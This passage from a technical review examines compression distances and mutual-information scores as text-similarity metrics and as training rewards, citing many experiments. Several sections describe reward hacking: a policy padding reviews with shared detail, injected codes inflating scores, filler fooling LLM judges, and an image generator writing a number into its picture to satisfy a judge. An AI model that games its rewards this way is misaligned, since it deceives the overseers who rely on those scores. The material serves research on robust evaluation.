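Tests on opinions come closer to this, and gzip does worse on them. Opitz used it to classify Twitter messages as positive or negative, where guessing is right half the time. With 1,000 labelled messages of each kind, gzip's nearest-neighbour accuracy was 55.9%, compared with 59.7% for word overlap and 69.2% for the trained word-count classifier. Sinai ran a similar test on Amazon reviews, excluding three-star reviews. Gzip's accuracy was 79.4%, compared with 89.6% for word counts.

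A positive and a negative review of the same kettle share most of their vocabulary, so a compression measure scores them as similar. *Context Steering* (2025) notes that the features behind a compression distance emerge from the data and are often hard to align with a particular task. A trained classifier can learn from labelled reviews that "disappointed" matters more than "kettle". The NCD does not learn from labels, which also makes it simple to use.

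Short texts also produce many tied scores. Sinai found that, on average, only 2.4% of the values in each column of the AG News distance table were unique. A typical AG News item compresses to about 185 bytes with gzip, so a one-byte difference, the smallest possible, changes the NCD by about 0.005. If a policy wrote 16 short answers to a prompt, several might get the same reward despite differences that would be clear to a reader.

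The method is fast enough for a reward, although a common complaint is that it is slow. Sinai's computer took 3 hours and 13 minutes on AG News because it compared each of 7,600 test items with 120,000 labelled ones, at a rate of almost 80,000 comparisons a second. A reward needs only one or a few comparisons for each candidate.

### Scoring translations

Translation metrics compare a candidate with a reference, just as a similarity reward does. In 2008 Steven Parker proposed one called BADGER, which combines the NCD with a method for normalising word forms. *Evaluating Machine Translations using mNCD* (Dobrinkat, Tapiovaara and colleagues, 2010) reports that BADGER agreed closely with word error rate, which counts the word edits that separate a candidate from its reference, but only weakly with METEOR, which can also match word stems and synonyms. Agreement with another metric is weak evidence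 of quality, so later comparisons with human judgement are more useful.

Dobrinkat, Väyrynen and colleagues (2010), in *Normalized Compression Distance Based Measures for MetricsMATR 2010*, tested 1 − NCD on translations between English and French, Spanish or German. Human judges had ranked the output of five translation systems at a time. The researchers ordered the 12 to 17 systems in each task by how often judges put them first, then measured how well each metric's order correlated with that one, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

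| Metric | Translations into English | Translations from English |
|---|---|---|
| 1 − NCD | 0.57 | 0.65 |
| 1 − NCD with flexible word matching | 0.61 | 0.67 |
| BLEU | 0.50 | 0.68 |

Averaged with two further kinds of human judgement, plain NCD's correlation was slightly higher than BLEU's for translation into English (0.66 against 0.65) and slightly lower for translation from English (0.71 against 0.75). These differences are small for so few systems. The researchers left out one task, English-to-Spanish news, because most metrics correlated negatively with human judgement there.

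Before compression, the version with flexible matching replaces a word in the reference with the candidate's word if the two are synonyms or share a stem. Flexible matching helped most for English, the only language for which it had synonyms. Even so, neither version came near the best metrics on translations into English. In the companion paper by Dobrinkat and colleagues, a version of METEOR reached 0.78 and the top metric 0.81.

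The correlations also overstate how useful the NCD is as a reward. Each system translated around 2,000 sentences, so errors on single sentences could cancel out. In training, each candidate gets its own reward, and single scores can be badly wrong. The table shows two examples that Dobrinkat and colleagues picked by hand.

| Candidate | Reference | 1 − NCD | METEOR (exact matches only) |
|---|---|---|---|
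| Begins "There is no effective means to stop a Tratsch" | Begins "There is no good way to halt gossip" | 0.41 | 0.31 |
| Begins "Or the lost tight meeting will be discovered" | Is about finding a lost pen on a colleague's desk | 0.42 | 0.09 |

The first candidate leaves the German word for gossip untranslated but conveys part of the meaning, while the second is nonsense. Their NCD scores are nearly the same. Fixed overhead and chance matches between short strings probably account for much of the 0.42, since a sentence gives a compressor very little data.

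When Dobrinkat and colleagues replaced more and more words in correct translations with random ones, 1 − NCD fell roughly in proportion to the number of changes, while BLEU fell more steeply over the first few. During training, a policy that writes poor translations might therefore get a clearer signal from the NCD than from BLEU when it improves a few words.

### Compressibility, diversity and machine writing

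Compression can also score text without a reference. The compression ratio is a text's compressed size divided by its original size, so a low ratio means the text is very repetitive. The ratio for a file of many answers joined together is a quick measure of their diversity. If a policy gives nearly the same answer every time, the file shrinks to little more than the size of one compressed answer. A developer could discourage this by adding a bonus for a high ratio.

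The bonus would be easy to game, because a policy optimised only for it would write gibberish. In *The Statistical Signature of LLMs*, Hadad, Loru and colleagues (2026) compared human and machine texts with strings of words drawn at random from the same vocabulary. The random strings had the highest compression ratios by a clear margin.

The ratio also measures something different from vocabulary diversity. In the same study, texts by OpenAI's GPT-4o models had comparatively varied vocabularies but still compressed better than human texts. The repetition was more in the texts' structure than in their individual words.

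Hadad and colleagues found evidence both for and against the idea that compressibility distinguishes machine text from human text. A later experiment in *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (Creanga and Dinu, 2026) also had mixed results.

| Texts compared | Length | Which compresses better under gzip? |
|---|---|---|
| Continuations of the same passages by people and six language models | 466 to 489 words | Machine text |
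| Wikipedia and Grokipedia, whose entries a language model rewrote and expanded | Up to hundreds of sentences | Machine text |
| Posts on Reddit and on Moltbook, a social network for AI agents | Mostly short posts | Human text, slightly |
| 200 samples from M4, a collection of human and machine texts | About 50 to 60 verbs each | Human text (0.541 against 0.587) |

Length explains part of the disagreement, because a short text gives gzip few earlier strings to reuse. For example, *Neural Normalized Compression Distance and the Disconnect Between Compression and Classification* (Hurwitz, Nicholas and Raff, 2024) reports a gzip ratio of 0.785 for AG News items, which average about 240 characters, and 0.593 for 20News texts, which are eight times as long. In the continuation experiment, machine text kept getting more compressible after about 20 sentences, while the ratio for human text levelled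 off. Most social media posts are too short for such a difference to develop.

The machine texts in the M4 samples contained about 18% fewer verbs than the human ones, so they were probably shorter. Between AG News and 20News, the ratio falls by about 0.06 each time the length doubles. At that rate, a text 18% shorter would have a ratio about 0.02 higher. This is a rough estimate from two different kinds of text, but it suggests that length accounts for less than half of the 0.046 gap.

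A text's genre and source also affect the result. DBpedia entries are a little longer than AG News items, yet have a higher ratio, 0.824, perhaps because they contain many names that occur only once. The M4 samples mix how-to guides, encyclopedia articles, Reddit posts, scientific abstracts and peer reviews. The gap between Grokipedia and Wikipedia narrows as the text approaches 500 sentences, which Hadad and colleagues attribute partly to the model having rewritten mainly the beginnings of articles.

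The prompt and the model can also change the direction of the difference between human and machine text. Hadad and colleagues suspect that instructions to chat like a person made the Moltbook agents write less regular text. In their continuation experiment, the GPT-4o models differed most from people. The Llama 3 models differed less, and instruction tuning moved them closer to human writing. Most of the machine text in M4 came from Bloomz, an older model that the other study did not include.

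The answer depends on the compressor, even for the same texts. Creanga and Dinu also measured how well GPT-2, an early language model, could predict the M4 samples. Its average perplexity, a measure of surprise, was 30.2 for machine text and 40.0 for human text, or about 4.9 and 5.3 bits per token when converted to code length. So the machine text was easier than the human text for GPT-2 to compress, but harder for gzip. Gzip responds to repetition within a text, while GPT-2 responds to how closely the text follows patterns it has learned from other texts.

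A classifier that combines several statistics can separate human from machine text better than a single compression ratio can. Hadad and colleagues trained one on several compression measures together with figures on vocabulary and word repetition. It was 93% accurate on the continuations, 85% on the encyclopedias and 88% on the social media posts. However, the corpus has six machine continuations for each human one, so a classifier that always answered "machine" would be right about 86% of the time on the continuations. The researchers caution that compression does not measure meaning, truth or quality. A reward for human-like compressibility would push a policy towards more repetition in some settings and less in others, with no direct connection to whether its answers were good.

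### Do better compressors measure similarity better?

In theory, better compressors should make the normalised compression distance (NCD) a better measure of similarity, because the NCD approaches the ideal distance as compressed lengths approach Kolmogorov complexity. The evidence supports this only weakly, and mainly for compressors that work in similar ways.

The clearest support comes from running one compressor at different strengths. Zstandard, a modern relative of gzip, has numbered levels, and higher levels run more slowly but produce smaller files. When Hurwitz and colleagues raised the level from 3 to 15 in their survey's experiments on text, malware and images, accuracy improved in 82 of 110 configurations. The average gain was 1.6 percentage points. The benefit was similarly small in the translation experiments, where replacing bzip2 with PPMZ, which compresses better, raised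 the NCD's correlation with human rankings from 0.57 to 0.60 for translations into English.

Better compression does not reliably mean better classification when compressors use different methods. Jiang and colleagues found that bzip2 needed only 2.57 bits per character on AG News, compared with 3.38 for gzip, but gave the worst classifications of the four compressors they tried. They suspect that bzip2's rearrangement of the text loses useful information about the order of characters. They also report a moderate correlation between compression and accuracy over all their results. Some of this correlation may reflect differences between the three collections they pooled, because one of them, Sogou news, is both easy to compress and easy to classify.

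Language models allow a much stronger test. In the 2024 experiment, Hurwitz and colleagues used RWKV, a 169-million-parameter language model, as a compressor to compute the NCD. They gave the classifier 5 to 100 labelled texts per category and compared its accuracy with that of gzip and two other ordinary compressors. The table shows compressed size as a share of original size, excluding the size of the model.

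| Collection | gzip | RWKV | Accuracy with RWKV |
|---|---|---|---|
| AG News | 0.785 | 0.248 | Higher than with ordinary compressors |
| 20News | 0.593 | 0.204 | About the same |
| DBpedia | 0.824 | 0.248 | Lower |

RWKV compressed AG News and DBpedia equally well, and gzip also compressed the two about equally. But RWKV classified texts better than gzip on one collection and worse on the other, so compression alone cannot explain the results. Two other small language models, GPT-2 and OPT, showed the same pattern on these collections. The ordinary compressor lzma made the short texts larger than the originals but classified them about as well as gzip did.

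The 2024 paper suggests that neural networks may differ in how well they find links between the two halves of a joined text. The later survey by Hurwitz and colleagues offers a more specific explanation, which is that two texts joined together are unlike anything in a language model's training data. Gzip isn't trained and only looks for matching strings. A language model predicts how the first text continues, so it may predict the start of an unrelated news story poorly even if the topic is the same.

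A rough calculation shows how this could distort the distance. RWKV encodes an average AG News item in about 470 bits. Suppose that an earlier story on the same topic saves 30 of those bits, and that the abrupt change of text adds 10 to 40, depending on how the first story ends. The distances would then reflect the stories' endings as much as their topics. Gzip encodes the same item in about 1,480 bits, and repeated topic words save more bits than they do with RWKV.

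A language model also gives less credit for predictable text, which may contribute as well. Words such as "quarterback" and "touchdown" predict each other, so matching them gets little credit even though they identify the category. This would be a drawback for sorting news but an advantage for a reward. Poor classification results do not necessarily mean that a language model would be poor at comparing two answers to the same question.

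Computing the distances was slow, so the experiment used only 100 test texts in each of five trials. Its models were also tiny by current standards. The survey cites a 2025 follow-up by the same researchers that included the larger Llama 3. The follow-up's title still includes the phrase "better compression yet worse accuracy".

If the join is the problem, a different way of combining the texts might fix it. In the survey's test on images of handwritten digits, the classifier got only 27% right when the researchers joined the data of two images end to end, as is usual with text, but 85% when they added the images together pixel by pixel. A developer who scores text with a language model could similarly put a sentence between candidate and reference, such as "Here is another answer to the same question", so that the joined text would look more like what the model had seen in training.

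## Do information-based scores withstand manipulation better than overlap metrics and LLM judges?

In tests with prepared edits, scores that estimate shared information resisted manipulation much better than LLM judges, which rate quality directly. The edits raised LLM judges' ratings in 18 to 26 of 30 tests, a score called GEM in 7, and two scores based on total variation in none. The advantage over surface metrics such as BLEU is less clear, and LLM judges still agree best with human ratings. None of these experiments used a file compressor such as gzip. The scores use language models to estimate mutual information, so they are related to the NCD but are not versions of it.

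### Four ways to score shared information

The simplest of these scores is the Generative Peer Prediction Mechanism, or GPPM. Lu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models*, designed it to reward informative peer reviews. A language model reads the candidate x and then assigns a probability to the reference y, which is another person's review of the same paper:

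GPPM(x,y) = log p(y|x)

The GPPM score is the negative code length of the reference given the candidate. It does not subtract what the model could predict without the candidate, so a short or conventional reference gives every candidate a high score. This matters when comparing scores across papers, but not when ranking several candidates against the same reference.

GEM, the Generative Estimator for Mutual Information, adds the missing subtraction. It comes from Xu, Schoenebeck and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking LLMs' Judgments with No Gold Standard*:

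GEM(x,y) = log p(ŷ|x̂) − log p(ŷ)

Without the hats, this is the PMI. The hats mean that another language model has summarised both texts and rewritten them in a standard style. In the main experiments, GPT-4o did the rewriting and Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model, supplied the probabilities. The rewriting is meant to remove "shortcuts", such as a shared writing style, that help Llama predict the reference but carry no information about the paper. A variant called GEM-S also puts a synopsis, such as the paper's abstract, in the prompt for both terms, so a candidate gets credit only for what it adds to the synopsis.

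TVD-MI, from Robertson and Koyejo, needs no probabilities, only a model's answers on whether two texts come from the same source:

TVD-MI = (share of matched pairs accepted) − (share of mismatched pairs accepted)

If the model accepts 90% of the matched pairs and 20% of the mismatched ones, the score is the difference, 0.70. *Identity-Link IRT for Label-Free LLM Evaluation* (2025) notes that this difference is a lower bound on the true total-variation information, and equals it only if the model gives the best possible answers. For a single candidate with one matched and one mismatched reference, yes-or-no answers allow only the scores −1, 0 and 1, so many candidates for the same prompt would tie.

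The statement-level variant, introduced by Xu and colleagues in their 2026 study, gives finer scores. One model call splits each reference into separate claims, and others decide whether the candidate supports each claim:

S(x) = (share of the matched reference's claims that x supports) − (the same share for unrelated references)

A candidate that supports six of the eight claims in its own reference and 10% of the claims in unrelated references scores 0.75 − 0.10 = 0.65. (The published formula counts each claim as +½ or −½, but the halves cancel, so the score is the same.) A remark that fits any paper, such as "more experiments would help", supports claims in many reviews, so subtracting the second term removes most of the credit for it.

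### Degradations and manipulations

The 2026 study by Xu and colleagues tested these scores on seven datasets: three of peer reviews, two of summaries and two of answers to questions. It edited the texts with degradations, which remove information and should lower a good score, and manipulations, which are meant to make a text look better without adding information and should not raise a good score.

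| Degradations | Manipulations |
|---|---|
| Swap in a response to a different task | Rephrase in a set style |
| Delete every other sentence | Append the same empty filler to every text |
| Delete every other sentence and have a model fill the gaps | Make the opinions more positive |
| Rewrite from weak context only, such as the abstract | Make the opinions more negative |
| Compress to about a tenth of the length | Hedge every claim |
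| Reverse the verdict | Push every claim to an extreme |

Some edits don't apply to every dataset. For example, a news summary has no verdict to reverse. Excluding these cases left 37 degradation tests and 30 manipulation tests. A score failed a degradation test if its average did not fall by a statistically significant amount, and it failed a manipulation test if its average rose by a statistically significant amount.

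| Score | Degradation tests failed (of 37) | Manipulation tests failed (of 30) |
|---|---|---|
| GEM | 5 | 7 |
| TVD-MI | 15 | 0 |
| Statement-level variant | 3 | 0 |
| Judge: Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 4 | 18 |
| Judge: GPT-5-mini | 5 | 19 |
| Judge: Claude Haiku 4.5 | 5 | 20 |
| Judge: GPT-4o-mini | 10 | 26 |

Some of the LLM judges' errors were large. GPT-4o-mini's ratings rose by 1.1 to 1.7 standard deviations when the reviews became more positive. Even the better judges preferred some texts that contained less information. Claude Sonnet 4.5 rated medical answers written from the question alone 1.18 standard deviations higher than the original answers. The information-based scores never rose significantly on texts written from weak context, though they often failed to fall.

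Claude Haiku 4.5 failed 20 manipulation tests as a judge, while TVD-MI and the statement-level variant failed none. The same model answered the questions for both of those scores, so the choice of model does not explain the difference. It seems easier to manipulate a model's quality ratings than its decisions about whether a text supports a given claim.

### How to read a result of zero

A score that gave every text the same number would also pass all 30 manipulation tests. TVD-MI's 15 failures on degradations show that it is partly insensitive too. In two of the three peer-review datasets, its score did not fall significantly when a review's verdict was changed from accept to reject or the reverse. The model only has to decide whether reviews concern the same paper, and a review with a changed verdict plainly still concerns the same paper. The scores from GEM and the statement-level variant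 fell in all three datasets.

A noisy score is also more likely to pass. On reviews from ICLR, a machine-learning conference, rephrasing raised GEM by 0.07 standard deviations with a margin of error of 0.05, which counted as a failure. Rephrasing raised TVD-MI by 0.08 on the medical answers, but the margin was 0.15, so it counted as a pass. The statement-level variant is less noisy than TVD-MI and reacts to most degradations, which makes its zero more convincing.

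The division into two kinds of edits also hides some ways to game TVD-MI. Compressing the medical answers to about a tenth of their length raised its average by 0.34 standard deviations. Compressing summaries raised it by 0.19 on one of the two summary datasets but lowered it by 0.52 on the other. Both increases were statistically significant. The study counts them as failures to penalise a degradation, but a policy trained on such texts would get higher rewards for very short answers. This fits the theoretical weakness of bounded measures, which barely increase with further detail once a text has enough to identify its source.

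### Agreement with human ratings

Four of the datasets include numerical human ratings. The table shows how well each score's ranking of the original texts correlates with them.

| Score | Student reviews, set 1 | Student reviews, set 2 | Summaries | Medical answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GEM | 0.46 | 0.48 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| TVD-MI | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Statement-level variant | 0.20 | 0.47 | 0.21 | 0.23 |
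| BLEU | −0.33 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.13 |
| ROUGE-L | −0.24 | 0.17 | 0.11 | 0.15 |
| Four LLM judges | 0.46 to 0.54 | 0.53 to 0.63 | 0.40 to 0.48 | 0.21 to 0.32 |

LLM judges are the most accurate on ordinary text in almost every comparison. GEM comes close to them on one set of student reviews, but on summaries and medical answers it is not meaningfully better than BLEU and ROUGE-L. A developer who replaces a judge with an information-based score gains resistance to manipulation but loses considerable accuracy on ordinary text.

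The choice of estimator can matter more than the choice of information measure. The study compared 12 designs, and on the second set of student reviews their correlations ranged from −0.40 to 0.48. The worst design and the statement-level variant both aim at total-variation information, and both split the reference into claims and put their questions to the same model. They differ in how they turn the answers into a score for one text. Let r be the factor by which the candidate makes the reference more likely. One version of the poor design computes

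½ · |1 − 1/r|

A candidate that makes the reference four times as likely scores 0.375, while one that makes it a quarter as likely scores 1.5. The average over many pairs is still correct, because total variation counts departures from independence in either direction. As a reward for single texts, however, the formula would favour candidates that contradict the reference.

The 2026 study tested only three of the 12 designs for resistance to manipulation, and it chose them for their agreement with human ratings. Its results therefore do not show that estimating mutual information generally makes a score robust.

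### Are BLEU and ROUGE any worse?

The 2026 study leaves surface metrics out of its main manipulation results but reports them in an appendix. On the first set of student reviews, BLEU rose significantly under five of the six manipulations and ROUGE-L under four. On the other six datasets, both metrics mostly fell. For example, rephrasing raised ROUGE-L by 0.47 standard deviations on the first set but lowered it on all six others.

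The 2024 paper by Xu and colleagues compares the metrics more directly, using human reviews of 300 conference papers. The figures are changes measured in standard deviations.

| Edit | BLEU | ROUGE-L | GPT-4o as judge | GEM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete every other sentence | −0.28 | −0.07 | −1.29 | −0.40 |
| Replace with a review based on the abstract | −0.69 | +0.02 | +0.72 | −0.19 |
| Rephrase with GPT-4o | −0.98 | +0.03 | +0.19 | −0.06 |
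| Rephrase with Llama 3.1 | −0.92 | +0.12 | +0.10 | −0.11 |
| Add meaningless filler | −0.17 | −0.20 | +0.11 | −0.06 |

BLEU passes all three manipulation tests here, since none of them raises its score. But the score falls more than three times as far when a model rephrases a review as when half the sentences are removed, because BLEU measures overlap in wording with the reference, which rephrasing usually reduces. GEM's pattern is more sensible, since its score falls more for missing content than for new phrasing.

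These manipulations are also more suited to fooling LLM judges than surface metrics. Filler and confident language can raise an LLM judge's score, but the known ways to raise BLEU or ROUGE are to copy phrases that the reference probably contains and to pack in keywords, and neither study tried those. The comparison with surface metrics therefore rests mainly on GEM's better balance between content and wording, not on a count of successful attacks.

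Part of GEM's resistance may come from the preliminary rewriting, since a model that summarises a review in a standard style will tend to remove filler before GEM scores it. When the researchers used Llama 3.2 90B instead of GPT-4o for this step, GEM rose by 0.12 when reviews were rephrased by Llama and by 0.14 when filler was added, both significant. Its correlation with instructors' grades also dropped, from 0.43 to 0.27. How much the step contributes is unclear from the paper's results for GEM without rewriting, because the figures for the three manipulations are identical to those for the three degradations, probably due to a copying error.

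### Ten domains and four attacks

Robertson and Koyejo had GPT-4o-mini translate, summarise or review texts from ten datasets under about 30 instructions. Some instructions were to do the task faithfully, possibly in an unusual style. Others were to distort the text, for example by changing facts or inventing a conspiracy, or to make minimal effort. The researchers then measured how many standard deviations separated the faithful responses from the problematic ones on each score.

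| Score | Average over the ten domains | Range |
|---|---|---|
| TVD-MI | 5.3 | 1.8 to 7.2 |
| LLM judge that sees the source | 3.5 | 0.3 to 8.1 |
| GPPM | 2.4 | 0.7 to 3.8 |
| PMI from a language model, as in GEM | 2.0 | 0.7 to 2.7 |
| BLEU or ROUGE | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.2 |
| LLM judge without the source | 0.3 | −1.7 to 3.3 |

The test somewhat favours information measures, because its labels depend on whether the instructions asked for information to be kept or lost, not on human ratings. The large separations also rely on averaging. For single pairs of responses, the AUC is the probability that a pair of faithful responses scores higher than a pair in which one is problematic, and guessing gives 0.50. TVD-MI's AUC was only 0.77 on Reddit stories, where it separated the two groups by 7.2 standard deviations, and 0.54 on peer reviews. A training run scores candidates one at a time, so the AUC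 is a better guide to how reliable the reward would be.

Four attacks changed the surface of the Reddit summaries. Case flipping affected every fifth character. Another attack altered the formatting and inserted short tags, and a third appended a fixed row of Xs. Pattern injection inserted three-character codes at regular intervals. The scores have different scales, so the signs in the table are easier to compare than the sizes.

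| Attack | Change in PMI | Change in GPPM | Change in TVD-MI | AUC of TVD-MI | AUC of judge with source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | | | 0.77 | 0.66 |
| Case flipping | −0.03 | −0.01 | +0.07 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Format tags | +0.46 | +0.23 | +0.08 | 0.75 | 0.67 |
| Row of Xs | +0.20 | +0.08 | +0.03 | 0.76 | 0.65 |
| Pattern injection | +0.21 | +0.97 | +0.11 | 0.71 | 0.54 |

TVD-MI ranked the attacked texts with an AUC above 0.70 throughout, while the LLM judge's AUC fell almost to chance under pattern injection. But the inserted patterns inflated all three information-based scores, including TVD-MI's, and raised GPPM's by 0.965.

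GPPM may have risen so much because it lacks PMI's subtraction. Once the candidate contains the codes, the language model can easily predict the same codes in the reference. If the score is an average per token, these easy tokens raise it. PMI subtracts the reference's log-probability without the candidate, and repeated codes soon become easy to predict there too, so much of the gain cancels. GPPM's ability to separate good-faith from problematic responses hardly changed under this attack, which suggests that most responses gained by similar amounts. PMI rose less but lost far more of that ability.

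### Why useless overlap escapes the data-processing inequality

The data-processing inequality covers edits like the row of Xs. The row is the same for every story, so it adds no true mutual information, and the 0.20 rise in PMI must be an estimation error.

Pattern injection is different because the researchers derived the codes from the context. If "context" means the story, two summaries of the same story carry the same code, and summaries of different stories usually carry different codes. Three hexadecimal digits can distinguish 4,096 stories, so the codes can add as many as 12 bits of shared information that is real but useless to a reader. The inequality does not rule this out, because it applies to someone who edits one text without further access to the source or the other text, and here both texts receive new material from the source.

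A policy can do the same without codes. Suppose a review makes one good criticism of a paper. The policy then adds details from the paper, such as the names of the datasets, the number of experiments and the contributions listed in the introduction. Another reviewer will probably mention some of these, so the shared information rises. The longer review contains information that the shorter one lacked, so it is not a processed version of the shorter one. It may also be worse for an author who wants criticism.

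Benchmark results from Xu and colleagues (2024) suggest that such overlap makes up much of a typical score. They had 20 language models review conference papers and computed three versions of GEM, using Llama 3.1 70B to estimate the probabilities.

| Reviewer | GEM | After allowing for the abstract | After also allowing for strengths and weaknesses stated by the authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 25.8 | 11.5 | 5.9 |
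| GPT-4o | 20.1 | 7.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 16.3 | 5.3 | 0.5 |

Claude 3 Opus loses more than three quarters of its score when the synopsis includes what the authors say about their own paper. Several models scored above human reviewers on plain GEM, but the humans came first on the strictest version. The researchers suspect that human reviewers leave out points the authors have already made because writing them down takes effort. Plain GEM treats these omissions as lost information.

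TVD-MI also rewards shared details in texts that are otherwise bad. In Robertson and Koyejo's peer-review experiment, faithful reviews averaged 0.901, reviews that altered the paper's results 0.893, and low-effort reviews 0.894. Real human reviews scored only 0.818. For news summaries, TVD-MI did penalise changed facts (0.371, against 0.702 for faithful summaries), but summaries that hinted at an invented conspiracy scored 0.623, close to the 0.636 for human-written ones.

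A different reference would not remove the problem. *Mutual Evaluation and Supervision without Peers* (Robertson, 2026) shows that information shared between two independent reports can only understate what a report contains about the task. If two reporters each misreport a coin toss 10% of the time, each report holds 0.53 bits about the toss, but the two reports share only 0.32 bits, because the second reporter's errors also lower the first one's score. Robertson instead estimates the information about the task itself, without a second reporter, by measuring how soon a model's repeated answers to the same task match, compared with answers to other tasks. But copying out the whole task would still get the maximum score.

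### What prepared edits cannot show

Under the theoretical guarantee, no edit can raise the average score by more than 2ε, where ε is the estimator's largest error. The 2024 benchmark suggests how large ε can be. Claude 3 Opus's reviews had an average GEM of 25.8 with the 70B model and 60.9 with the 8B model. The true mutual information between the reviews and the references is a single value, so at least one estimate is off by 17.5 or more, and 2ε is at least 35 for that estimator. Even on the 8B scale, the best and worst of the 20 reviewers were only about 20 points apart. A constant error would be harmless because it cancels when texts are compared, and the two models did rank the reviewers in nearly the same order. But the guarantee can't rule out successful manipulation here, so the experiments are the main evidence.

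Those experiments test only particular edits, and a small change to an edit can reverse the result. GEM passed the rephrasing test on conference reviews in 2024, when the instructions were mainly to improve the language. It failed in 2026, when the instructions also allowed the model to reorganise the review. Xu and colleagues suggest that the new order made the review easier to match with the reference. Nobody had searched for this weakness, whereas a training run would compare thousands of such variations and reinforce whichever ones scored higher.

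Neither Xu and colleagues nor Robertson and Koyejo tested an agent that searches for whatever raises the score, as both groups acknowledge. Such an agent might, for example, add as much detail from the source as possible, which Robertson and Koyejo expect could raise measured overlap while making the text worse.

The statement-level variant, which has the best record in these tests, has an obvious weakness that such an agent could exploit. Its first term is the recall of the reference's claims, and rewarding recall led Wang and colleagues' judge to write far too many points. The second term penalises points that would fit other papers, but not wrong guesses about this one. Suppose a reviewer adds 20 specific objections to a review, and two of them match claims in a ten-claim reference. The score rises by up to 0.20, and the other 18 objections don't lower it unless they support claims about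 unrelated papers. None of the six manipulations adds specific guesses like these.

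## What happens when a model is trained on such a reward?

Nobody appears to have published an experiment that trains a language model to maximise an NCD or gzip similarity score. The nearest evidence comes from melodies that a search program evolved towards a low NCD, image generators trained to produce large or small JPEG files, and language models trained on likelihood rewards. The likelihood results depend heavily on whether the policy writes the text being scored. If it does, it can raise its reward with empty but predictable words. Rewards for making a fixed text more predictable have done better, although the evidence is thin. None of these experiments firmly shows whether compression-based rewards are better or worse than BLEU, which worked well as a reward in a larger experiment.

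### Melodies evolved towards a low NCD

Alfonseca, Cebrián and Ortega (2006), in *Testing Genetic Algorithm Recombination Strategies and the Normalized Compression Distance*, evolved melodies to resemble existing pieces of music, which they call guides. They used a genetic algorithm, a search method modelled on natural selection. It starts with 64 random melodies and repeats three steps:

1. Compute the NCD between each melody and the guides, considering only the intervals between successive notes.
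2. Delete the 16 melodies with the highest distances.
3. Pair up the 16 best melodies at random and create 16 new ones by recombining the parents' notes and making a few random changes.

In a typical run, the distance fell from 0.930 to 0.644 over 2,500 rounds. A version that switched partway through to a different way of recombining the parents reached 0.643 after only 600 rounds, or about 9,700 melodies.

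Cebrián Ramos gives the distances for three melodies that each had two guides. The compressor was LZ77, the method behind gzip's pointers. The last column of the table is an estimate that assumes the distance from a piece to itself is close to 0.

| Guides | Distance between the guides | Distances from the new melody to the guides | Total for the new melody | Total for a copy of one guide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
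| Two songs by Cole Porter | 0.81 | 0.67 and 0.72 | 1.39 | About 0.81 |
| Two Chopin preludes | 0.96 | 0.61 and 0.74 | 1.35 | About 0.96 |
| Two pieces by Mozart | 0.90 | 0.65 and 0.58 | 1.23 | About 0.90 |

Each new melody is closer to both guides than the guides are to each other, so the search did find something they share. But the program's objective was to minimise the sum of the two distances, and a copy of either guide would have had a much lower sum. The search produced new music only because it was too weak to find such a copy.

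With "Yankee Doodle" as the only guide, the program reached a distance of 0.43. The first six notes of the resulting melody match notes 7 to 12 of the original. With LZ77, a matching fragment lowers the distance wherever it appears, so this small example fits the prediction that an NCD reward encourages a policy to rearrange pieces of the reference.

The evidence that the melodies were good is weak. Alfonseca and colleagues state that some have "a significant similarity to the style of well-known authors", and Cebrián Ramos found that parts of the Mozart melody sounded like a mixture of its two sources. Neither work describes a test with independent listeners. The program also took each note's length from the guides, so some of the resemblance may come from rhythm.

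In *Computer-Generated Music Using Grammatical Evolution*, Abu Dalhoum, Alfonseca and colleagues (2008) generated the melodies with a set of rewriting rules. Their best-known examples were further from the guides, at a distance of 0.58 for "Yankee Doodle" and 0.67 for a Chopin prelude. The simpler program had come within 0.39 of the same prelude. In one experiment they also let the rhythm evolve and computed the NCD on strings that encoded both pitch and length. They again judged the results by their own impressions, such as that one melody sounded "lighter" than another.

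### Image generators and JPEG size

Language models have not been trained on rewards that use compression to compare a candidate with a reference, but some of their rewards use compression in other ways. *Seq2Seq2Seq* (2026) trains a model to rewrite a text as a short sequence of tokens from which a second model can restore the original. The reward combines the length of the sequence with the restoration error. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (2026) uses compressed size only to cancel the reward for very repetitive answers.

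Experiments with image generators show more directly what happens when a real compressor supplies the reward. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (2023) used the size of an image's JPEG file as a reward. JPEG is a lossy format, so it saves space by discarding fine detail. The generator trained to produce large files eventually produced noise with no recognisable content.

The problem here was rewarding complexity without any requirement on the content. The compressor worked correctly, since an ideal compressor would also assign noise a large size. An NCD reward would not favour noise in this way, because noise shares nothing with the reference.

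The same work also trained a generator to draw the right number of animals for prompts such as "five tigers", with a vision-language model as the judge. The generator learned to write the number in the picture instead, and the judge accepted this. Both rewards failed under optimisation, but the judge failed because it misread the picture, whereas the compressor failed even though it measured what it was supposed to.

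*Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards* (2023) reports a similar loss of meaning, with strong fine-grained texture all over the image. This method used a differentiable version of JPEG, so it could calculate how each pixel affected the reward instead of relying on trial and error. JPEG rewards are still common as test tasks, for example in *Reward-guided Fine-Tuning of One-Step Generative Models via Wasserstein Gradient Flow* (2026).

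The training method affects how much damage such a reward does. *Simple Endpoint Reward Finetuning* (2026) rewards images that change little under JPEG compression:

reward = −(sum of squared pixel differences between the image and its JPEG version)

A blurred image scores well because it has little detail to lose. At about the same reward, several competing methods produced severe blur, flattened textures or a shrunken subject, while the paper's own method kept the subject and most of the detail. It also scored higher on separate models of human preference. Images with the same reward can therefore differ greatly in quality, so an experiment with one training method may be weak evidence about another.

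### Five rewards for a summariser

The most detailed comparison of information-based rewards for a language model is a small experiment in *Poirot Confronts Goodhart*, a personal blog post. The policy's task was to summarise 48 logs of a software agent trying to fix a problem in a program. It saw up to the first 2,048 tokens of each log and wrote a summary of up to 256 tokens.

The policy was Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct, a small open model. A frozen model of the same size supplied the probabilities for the rewards. At each step, the training algorithm, GRPO, sampled four summaries of one log and reinforced those that scored above the average of the four. A penalty discouraged the policy from drifting far from the starting model. Claude Sonnet 4 rated the summaries' faithfulness to the log from 1 to 5, without being told which reward was used in training. Before this training, the policy averaged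 2.1.

Write C for the summary, which the post calls the compression, and O for the original log.

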